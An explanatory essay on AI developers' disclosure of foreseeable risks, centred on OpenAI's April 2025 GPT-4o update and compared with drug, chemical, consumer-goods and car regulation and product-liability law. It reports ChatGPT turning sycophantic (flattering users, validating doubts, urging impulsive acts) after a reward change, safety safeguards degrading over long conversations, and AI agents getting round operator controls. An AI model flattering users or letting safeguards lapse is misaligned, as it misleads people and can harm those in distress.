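# Disclosure of foreseeable risks by AI developers: voluntary norms and mandatory rules

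## What it means to disclose a foreseeable AI risk

Disclosing an AI risk means telling other people what harm an AI model may do. The company that trained the model usually does this, because it ran the tests and holds the records. The information might interest the model's users, firms that build products on it, governments, and the public affected by it. For most of the field's short history, companies decided for themselves what to publish. The European Union and several US states now require some disclosure by law. People disagree about whether these laws are needed, since companies publish a fair amount voluntarily and a legal duty does not guarantee that what they publish is useful.

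### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a change to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

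Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

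OpenAI published two post-mortems, or reports on a failure. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) found that account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one, dated 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

In its longer account, OpenAI describes how the fault arose. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy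 in check.

OpenAI has acknowledged that, before release, its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and some expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that it had "an entire section" on the subject. Yet none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. The tests it did run had good results, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of these results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

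OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, though they give different impressions of what the company knew at release.

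After the release, OpenAI learned how strong the effect was and roughly what had caused it. OpenAI also said one of its biggest lessons was that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Users had received almost no warning. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, did not proactively announce it, and later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

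### Known, foreseeable and residual risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory US standards agency, treats a risk in *Framing Risk* (2023) as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A foreseeable risk is a possible harm that the developer already knows of or would find with reasonable testing and attention. A duty to disclose only known risks would reward developers who avoid looking for others.

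The April update shows the gap between the two. OpenAI knew that models can become sycophantic, but it did not know how sycophantic this one was because it had no test. The risk was probably still foreseeable. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's defence is that evaluations will not catch everything, and that changes which look harmless separately may do harm together. This is a fair point about the cause but a weaker one about the effect, because a company can measure whether a model flatters people without understanding why it does.

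Harm to people in mental distress is a harder case. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's language model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was referring to chatbots trained to keep people coming back, not specifically to the April update. Her account supports the claim that people inside OpenAI had recognised this kind of harm years earlier, but it does not show that anyone predicted its scale in 2025.

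A side effect is an unintended harm from a product that people use as intended or in a predictable way. Sycophancy fits this definition closely because it arose in ordinary use, such as asking a chatbot for its opinion, and nobody had to trick the model or break a rule. This may be one reason the problem reached users. At OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

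Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. According to NIST, documenting it makes the provider think through the risks of deployment and tells end users what might go wrong. OpenAI's remedy in April left some risk in place. The company described the restored version as more balanced, but that version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI described residual risk more clearly that August, after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide and then taken his own life, sued the company. It acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations, which told people which safeguard might fail and under what conditions.

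### Who holds the information and who needs it

The developer is the organisation that trains a model, a deployer builds the model into a product or service, and a user is the person who uses that product or service. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, which makes the case simpler than many others. Around 2020 it was only the developer for Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology. Each company had some of the information a lonely user would have wanted. Replika's staff could see that many users were falling in love with their chatbots, and OpenAI's staff knew that nobody had trained the model to provide therapy.

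According to NIST, developers often lack information about how others will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. Developers and deployers therefore need to share risk information with each other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

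The four main audiences for disclosure need different things:

| Audience | What it has to decide | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to trust an answer | The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |
| Business customers | Whether a model suits their product | Google's model card for PaLM 2, with intended uses and known limitations |
| Regulators | Whether to step in | A confidential report on a large training run |
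| The public | Whether a company's conduct is acceptable | The system cards in which OpenAI describes safety tests for big launches |

The model card and the training-run report are examples from *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. According to the report, Google had published a card for PaLM 2 but, at the time of writing, nothing comparable for Bard, the chatbot through which ordinary people used the model. A disclosure can therefore serve one audience without reaching another. The ChatGPT notice was true and reached users, but a warning about mistakes does little to prepare them for a chatbot that agrees with them too readily.

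In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators, partly because of trade secrets and partly because test results can help attackers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that some details should go only to governments or auditors. They still think policy should often prioritise disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm. The April episode supports their view, because OpenAI's own tests missed the problem and its users found it within a weekend.

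Timing matters as much as audience. Before release, a developer can report only what it has and has not tested, and developers easily forget to report the gaps. On 25 April OpenAI could truthfully have told users that it had not tested the new version for sycophancy and that some of its testers were uneasy, even without knowing how large the problem was.

Once a model is in use, the developer can observe its effects on real people and collect figures that no laboratory test could produce. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and published the results, which showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is equivalent to 560,000 people.

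After an incident, the developer can explain what went wrong, as OpenAI did in its post-mortems. On 16 October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, takes significant uninstructed actions that get round its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they also cover near-misses, events that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident. The agencies ask developers to report both kinds of event to the government and, where appropriate, to give the public details as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order has told US agencies to use in place of "artificial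 intelligence".)

### From promise to statute

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote this promise itself, decides what counts as a limitation, and can change its mind.

Companies can also make joint commitments as an industry. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers agreed to be open with the public and to give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitments rely on peer pressure and embarrassment for enforcement.

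A technical standard makes disclosure more precise. NTIA complained that when developers choose their own formats, readers struggle to tell obfuscation from honest ignorance, and a common template would make omissions visible. The NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz is meant to become a voluntary consensus standard, agreed in a standards organisation. Such a standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a public claim invokes it. The word "shall" in its text marks a requirement that a developer must meet if it claims to follow the standard.

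Lawmakers can encourage firms to follow a named standard by offering a safe harbour, which protects firms that comply from liability or penalties. Even without a safe harbour, Bommasani and colleagues argue, developers that disclose their practices and let outsiders verify them may reduce their exposure to lawsuits. In either case, a firm that does not value the legal benefit can decline to take part. A statute with penalties removes that option. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to disclose information about their models to governments and to firms further down the supply chain.

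The history of tobacco suggests that stronger legal force does not necessarily produce better information. From 1966, US law required cigarette packs to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The manufacturers' own research had confirmed the danger, and Bommasani and colleagues recount how the companies lobbied for that single line in place of a stronger warning. OpenAI's second post-mortem, which no law required, was far more informative than the cigarette label. But OpenAI published it after the harm had occurred, and outsiders had to take most of it on trust until reporters talked to the staff.

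The legal force of a disclosure arrangement does not determine the quality of the information it produces. Promises, commitments, standards, safe harbours and statutes should all be judged by whether they get accurate, useful risk information to the people who need it while they can still act on it.

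## How regulators make makers of drugs, cars, consumer goods and chemicals disclose risks

Makers of medicines, industrial chemicals, household goods and cars had legal duties to disclose risks long before anyone proposed such duties for AI developers. In the United States a separate agency runs each system, and the four differ in what obliges a company to speak, who hears about the risk and how soon:

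| | What triggers the duty | Who hears | Deadline | Who checks | What silence can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A serious reaction that the label does not list | The regulator, then doctors and patients through the label | 15 calendar days | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Loss of approval, prosecution |
| Chemicals at work | Making or importing a hazardous chemical | Employers and their workers | With the first shipment | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Fines |
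| Consumer goods | Information that reasonably points to a dangerous product | The regulator, at first in confidence | 24 hours | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Fines, and prison for wilful silence |
| Cars | A safety defect, plus routine data every quarter | The regulator, then owners | Five working days for a defect | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Fines, but no criminal penalty for silence alone |

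### Drugs

A drug company must disclose risks before it sells a drug. It tests the drug in clinical trials, submits the results to FDA, and may start selling only after the agency approves both the drug and its label. The label is a long document written mainly for doctors. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the sections a label must contain and their order. A boxed warning, if the drug has one, comes before the section on what the drug is for and covers the gravest risks, usually death or serious injury. The contraindications section identifies patients who should not take the drug. The adverse reactions section reports the side effects seen in the trials and how often they occurred.

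The present format of drug labels dates from 2006. In the Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), FDA describes adding a summary and a table of contents, and changing the definition of "adverse reaction" to make that section more useful to doctors. The definition now excludes events that merely happened while someone was taking the drug. A trial with thousands of participants will record many unrelated events, such as colds and sprained ankles, and listing them all would make the important reactions harder to find.

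According to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, companies must list adverse reactions seen in trials separately from those reported after the drug went on sale. In a trial, the company knows how many people took the drug, so it can state a rate and compare it with the rate on placebo. Later reports can show that a reaction exists, but seldom how common it is, because they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

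Once a drug is on sale, the company must send FDA every report of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of receiving it. It must also keep written procedures for collecting and evaluating such reports, according to the eCFR. "Serious" covers outcomes such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, and "unexpected" means that the current label does not list the reaction. Reactions already on the label go into slower periodic reports.

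If the reports point to a new danger, the company can strengthen a warning at once while FDA reviews the change. The company needs reasonable evidence of a causal link, but not proof. Since 2007, FDA has also had the power to order safety changes to the label.

Drug manufacturers mostly meet the 15-day deadline for reporting serious, unexpected adverse events to the FDA. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) compared when manufacturers received reports with when the FDA did, in a research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine. Of about 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, roughly 10% arrived late, and reports of deaths were late more often than other reports.

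Far more reactions are lost before a report reaches the company, because US doctors and patients have no general duty to report them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had tried to estimate how many reactions go unreported. Such studies search intensively for reactions, for instance in patients' records, and then count how many reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. In 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, a median of 85% went unreported.

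These studies used widely varying methods, so 94% is not an estimate for any one country. But even at the lower figure, a regulator relying on spontaneous reports would see only about one serious case in seven. Drug regulators can tolerate this because the drugs have already been through trials.

### Chemicals

Chemical makers created the safety data sheet, a document for workers that describes a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. By the 1940s the American chemical industry's trade association was publishing these sheets for common substances. No general law required companies to supply them, and many workers knew the products they handled only by trade name.

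In the early 1980s states and cities began to pass "right to know" laws, and their differing requirements gave chemical companies a reason to prefer a single federal rule. OSHA issued the Hazard Communication Standard in November 1983. It required manufacturers and importers to assess the hazards of their chemicals and send buyers a sheet describing them, and employers to keep the sheets where workers could read them. At first the rule covered only employers in manufacturing. Unions challenged that limit in court and won, and in 1987 OSHA extended the rule to other industries.

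The 1983 rule specified what a sheet had to contain but left the layout to each company. Industry then wrote a common 16-section layout, which the American National Standards Institute published in 1993 as a voluntary standard. In 2012, almost thirty years after the original rule, OSHA required 16 sections in a fixed order when it adopted an international system for classifying chemicals.

A safety data sheet can follow the required layout and still be inaccurate, and OSHA does not approve sheets in advance. When Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995) had experts check a sample of sheets, only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. The study predates the required layout, but the layout does not stop companies from filling in headings carelessly, which causes most such errors.

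Another weakness of OSHA's rule is that it does not require companies to test their chemicals. A company must gather existing evidence about a chemical and update the safety data sheet within three months of learning something significant, but a poorly studied chemical can still have a reassuring sheet. Any duty that covers only known risks has this problem, which drug law avoids by requiring trials.

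Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon.

### Consumer goods

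No agency approves toasters, toys or space heaters before they go on sale, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) depends heavily on companies to report problems, as section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires. The U.S. Code applies this duty to every manufacturer, distributor and retailer that "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it violates a safety rule, a ban or certain voluntary standards. *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report*, in In Compliance Magazine, adds the remaining trigger, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), whether a hazard is substantial depends on factors such as the pattern of the defect, how many units the company has sold and how badly they could hurt someone.

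The company has 24 hours to report. If it is truly uncertain whether it must, CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows it a reasonable time to investigate, but it may not wait until it is certain. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report." Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the duty can arise with the first information about a possible hazard, and a company may report while denying that its product is defective. A heater maker with a few credible complaints of melted plugs might therefore have to report before its engineers had found the cause.

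The public may not hear about a reported hazard until much later, and families go on using the product in the meantime. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act normally requires CPSC to give a company 15 days to comment before it releases information that identifies the company's product, and to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. The limits are tighter for section 15(b) reports, which CPSC generally cannot publish unless the company agrees, the two sides have settled on a remedy, the agency has begun legal proceedings, or it finds that public health and safety require disclosure. The argument for these limits is that companies will report early, and on thin evidence, only if early reports are not publicized.

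A company that knowingly fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations, and wilfully failing to report is a crime. Gree USA sold dehumidifiers that caught fire, and in 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two of its executives of failing to report the defect. They were the first individuals prosecuted for that offence.

President Trump removed CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. Another commissioner resigned that August, after he and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, voted to give the chairman nearly all of the commission's authority. Feldman then ran the agency alone for about a year, although the act requires three commissioners for a quorum, or two for a limited period (Mondaq, *No Quorum No More?*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*, written during that year,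 no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal.

Two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, restored the CPSC's quorum on 8 September 2026, according to the agency's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the removal of the three Democratic commissioners, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reported. The decision strengthens the president's control over a commission that Congress designed to be independent.

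The reporting duty has survived all this, but there may be fewer people to enforce it. CPSC had about 545 employees in fiscal year 2024 and asked for money to pay 459 in 2026, Mondaq reports. Former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). But Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, told senators that average monthly recalls were up 73% and that unilateral warnings, which CPSC issues without the company's cooperation, were up 159%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026). In October 2026 CPSC announced that its inspector general had recognised progress on longstanding management problems.

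Both accounts could be right, since a smaller agency can issue more warnings. Neither shows how many companies knew of a hazard and did not report it, which readers would need to know to judge whether section 15(b) is working.

### Cars and the General Motors ignition switch

A car maker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days, and the filing starts a recall. Congress added a second duty in the TREAD Act of 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, killed more than a hundred people. Every quarter, manufacturers must now send NHTSA the claims they have received about deaths and injuries, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and similar reports. They must send these early-warning data whether or not they believe there is a safety defect.

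The General Motors (GM) ignition switch case tested both duties. In several small GM cars of the 2000s, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, the key turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to open in a crash. GM later admitted to a detailed statement of facts, attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that records what its staff knew year by year.

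GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres for the ignition switch. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short. The engineer in charge did not want to delay production and approved it anyway.

Customers complained almost immediately that the Cobalt stalled. In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove one and found that a driver's knee could switch off the engine. GM told the press that this could happen "in rare cases when a combination of factors is present" and that it did not consider it a safety concern. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead it sent dealers a bulletin offering a key insert to customers who complained, and only about 430 people received one. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so a dealer who searched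 for that word would not have found the bulletin.

Many of the engineers seem to have believed the fault was only a nuisance. They had not connected the switch with the airbags. Other employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work without power. GM was hearing about fatal crashes from July 2004, when a 37-year-old woman died in an Ion whose airbags had failed to open. In April 2006 the engineer in charge ordered a stronger switch for new cars but, against company practice, kept the old part number. When investigators later wondered why the problem appeared only in older cars, they could not tell from the part that it had changed.

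By 2007 a police officer in Wisconsin and a team at Indiana University had examined a crash that killed two teenagers, and each had concluded that the position of the ignition switch kept the airbags from opening. NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures in the spring of 2007. GM had one engineer track the crashes, but its product investigators did not follow up. In 2011 GM's lawyers, who were settling claims from the victims' families, pressed for an investigation.

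In the spring of 2012, GM staff at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and measured the force with a scale for weighing fish. A more careful test in May confirmed the result. Prosecutors say GM knew of a safety defect from about then. The company had five working days to report it but took about 20 months.

Managers spent much of that time on the remedy, the supply of parts and the explanation they would give. Meanwhile GM dealers, who had not been told about the defect, sold about 800 used cars with the old switch and a GM certificate covering the ignition system. At two meetings, GM staff assured NHTSA that the company dealt with defects promptly. At the second, they said GM took an average of 13 days to reach a decision once a problem entered the formal recall process. The switch did not enter that process until November 2013. By then, a lawyer for the family of a woman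 killed in Georgia had shown GM's engineer X-ray photographs of the old and new parts. GM announced a recall of about 700,000 vehicles on 7 February 2014 and had expanded it to more than 2 million by March.

The number of deaths attributed to GM's ignition switch depends on the standard of proof. GM first counted 13 and by 2015 acknowledged 15. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, out of 4,343 claims, and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The fund was deliberately generous. It carried out no technical evaluations and ignored drivers' own contribution to a crash, and 61% of the eligible claims involved another possible factor, such as drink or an unfastened seat belt (Autoblog, 2015). The true death toll is probably above 15 and may be well below 124.

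Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM paid $35 million for missing the deadline, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. It also paid $7,000 a day until it gave NHTSA a written report. The Associated Press noted that the $35 million was less than a day's revenue for GM. It put GM's revenue for the quarter at $37.4 billion, or about $35 million every two hours. Congress has since raised the cap to $105 million, before inflation adjustments, which would have been about six hours of GM's revenue at that rate.

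The larger sum, a $900 million forfeiture, came from the criminal case, in which prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal facts from a regulator. Congress had set no criminal penalty for the failure to report itself. The prosecutor, Preet Bharara, told reporters that his office applied the laws "as we find them", according to Courthouse News. GM also accepted an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the terms, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

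Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that GM had asked him to find out why it took so long to address its ignition switch flaws. He conducted more than 350 interviews and found pervasive incompetence and neglect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He was not a disinterested judge, because his firm also represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors, but the statement of facts supports much of his account.

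The GM case also points to a flaw in the duty, which is that the five days run only from when somebody has "determined" that a defect is safety-related. At GM, only a committee of three vice-presidents could make that decision, and no single employee had authority to tell NHTSA. As long as the matter stayed off the committee's agenda, GM could act as though it had determined nothing. Prosecutors rejected that reading and counted from when staff knew, but only after the fact. Section 15(b) leaves less room for delay because its deadline runs from when a company has information that would lead a reasonable company to suspect a hazard.

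The early-warning data should have made up for GM's silence, but it did not help enough. NHTSA had information linking the switch to fatal crashes as early as 2007, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that the agency had identified the airbag failures as a possible safety problem and then decided not to investigate.

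Manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 broad categories, and similar faults often ended up in different ones, according to National Law Review. NHTSA had given them little guidance, and the heads of its investigations considered the resulting data "of little use", according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The auditors also found that staff did not follow standard statistical practice when analysing the data or screen consumers' complaints thoroughly. A regulator can receive the right information and still miss a danger if it cannot compare different companies' reports.

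### The European Union's rule for consumer goods

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, imposes much the same duties as section 15(b). A manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and notify national authorities through an online portal. It must also report any accident in which the product caused death or serious harm, without undue delay after learning of it.

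The European rule regulates what the public reads more closely than the American one does. Authorities publish alerts about dangerous products on a website called Safety Gate, and recall notices must follow a set format. A notice may not use expressions that make the risk sound smaller, and the regulation's examples include "voluntary", "precautionary" and "in rare situations". GM's 2005 statement about "rare cases" would probably have broken this rule if it had appeared in a recall notice. But the regulation could not have forced GM to admit that its product was dangerous, and GM's delay came before any recall notice existed.

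### What a general-purpose AI model lacks

Each of these regimes covers a defined product, specifies which company must report, prescribes at least part of the report's form, and gives a public body the power to demand records. A general-purpose AI model, which people can use for almost any task, fits some of these features better than others.

A legislature can easily decide who must report. It can assign the duty to the developer alone or to deployers too, just as section 15(b) binds both manufacturers and retailers. A developer that runs its own chatbot may know more about harm to its users than a drug company knows about harm to patients. When OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, it had the conversations and knew the total number of users, whereas a drug company waits for doctors to report problems. The developer's advantage shrinks when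 other firms build its model into their own products, since those firms may be the ones that see the harm.

The AI industry does not yet have a common format for disclosing risks. NIST's draft templates are a start, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that agreeing on headings can take decades and will not by itself make the contents accurate. Companies can also fill in the same form but mean different things by its categories, as the car data show. AI developers would need shared definitions of the harms they count, much as FDA had to define an adverse reaction.

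NIST can publish templates for records but cannot make an AI developer hand over its test results. FDA, CPSC and NHTSA can all demand documents from the companies they regulate. The EU and some US states have begun to create comparable powers over AI developers, but no US federal agency oversees AI models the way FDA oversees drugs.

A defined product is the hardest part of these disclosure systems to reproduce for AI. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, so the company knows what to test and everyone else knows which reactions count as side effects. A chatbot has no such list of uses. The same model may write a contract for one user and talk to a lonely teenager, and no developer can test it for everything people will ask of it.

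A developer can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI kept the name "GPT-4o" after the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, much as GM kept the same part number for two different switches. A law could require a new version number for every change that might affect safety, and a new account of what the developer had tested. That would deal with the changes but would not settle which of a model's many uses the tests should cover.

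## The duty to warn in product liability law, and its use against AI developers

Under American product liability law, an injured person can sue a company for compensation if it failed to warn of a danger in its product. Judges developed most of this duty to warn case by case, long before companies sold chatbots. Since 2024, families have used it to sue AI developers, though courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

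### What a plaintiff has to prove

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the case law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding until a court adopts it, and states adopt some parts and not others. For example, Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, notes that Minnesota does not require plaintiffs in design cases to prove that a feasible alternative existed. California, where most of the chatbot injury suits are pending, has its own warning rule, which covers risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when the company sold the product.

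Section 2(c) of the Restatement treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". A plaintiff therefore has to show that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, that the lack of a warning caused the injury, and that courts award compensation for that kind of injury.

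Courts have had trouble deciding what a reasonable warning is, because warnings cost almost nothing to write and, after any accident, a lawyer can think of one that might have prevented it. But too many warnings can confuse users or lead them to stop reading, according to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, an online teaching text. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss legal scholarship, supports a proposal to make plaintiffs propose a "reasonable alternative warning", much as they must propose a safer design in a design case.

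A seller does not have to warn of dangers that are obvious or generally known, such as the risk of being cut by a kitchen knife.

When a company learns of a danger only after the sale, Section 10 requires a warning if a reasonable seller would give one. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, whether a warning would reach them in a form they could act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

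A warning to an expert intermediary can also be enough. Drug companies generally warn doctors and rely on them to warn patients. The American Law Institute describes a Utah case in which the court extended this rule beyond drugs. The manufacturers argued that they had met any duty to an injured passenger by warning the person who bought the vehicle. Under the Restatement, courts weigh how serious the danger is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether it was practical for the seller to warn the user directly.

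### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI described a weakness in ChatGPT that fits these rules unusually well. OpenAI said the chatbot's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

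OpenAI knew of the risk by the time it published this, but it is harder to establish when it first knew, or should have known. The company wrote that it had "learned over time" and gave no date. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, died in April 2025, so a warning claim in his case depends on what the company knew or could have found out before then.

OpenAI could have found the weakness by testing long conversations. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. The following February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This later work shows that such tests are possible, but it doesn't show that a careful developer would have run them in 2024. If other developers were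 not running them either, OpenAI could cite industry custom as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

Once OpenAI had good reason to believe that the safeguards weakened, it should have told the people who most needed to know: ChatGPT's users, the parents of teenage users, and businesses building their own chatbots on its models. This would have been far easier for OpenAI than for a toaster maker, which seldom knows who owns its toasters, because OpenAI has its users' accounts and can put a message inside the conversation where the danger arises. It already had a way to deliver the warning, since a few weeks before its statement it had started showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, though these gave users no reason to distrust the next answer.

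Section 10 may not be necessary here. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT anew in every conversation, whereas a toaster maker sells each toaster once, so a court could treat each conversation as a new occasion for the ordinary duty to warn.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that the danger was obvious. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, and ChatGPT has a notice about this, but few would guess that its protection against harmful advice on suicide weakens as a conversation gets longer. Seeing a suicide hotline number early in a conversation might even make a user more confident that the protection works.

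The rule on intermediaries does little to help OpenAI with its own app, because no doctor or other expert stands between ChatGPT and its users. It helps more when another company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could then argue that it had warned the company and had no practical way to reach the chatbot's users. But if OpenAI never told the company about the risks of long conversations, it has no warning to rely on.

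For Adam himself, causation is the weakest part of the claim. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, another on-screen warning might have made no difference. A determined user could even have learned from it that persistence would eventually get around the safeguards.

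A warning to Adam's parents would have had a better chance of working. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that their complaint accuses OpenAI of "failing to warn parents about known dangers". Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Parents who think of a chatbot as a homework aid have little reason to look at the conversations, but they might look if they knew about this weakness. Nobody can prove what his parents would have done, but that is true of almost every warning a company failed to give.

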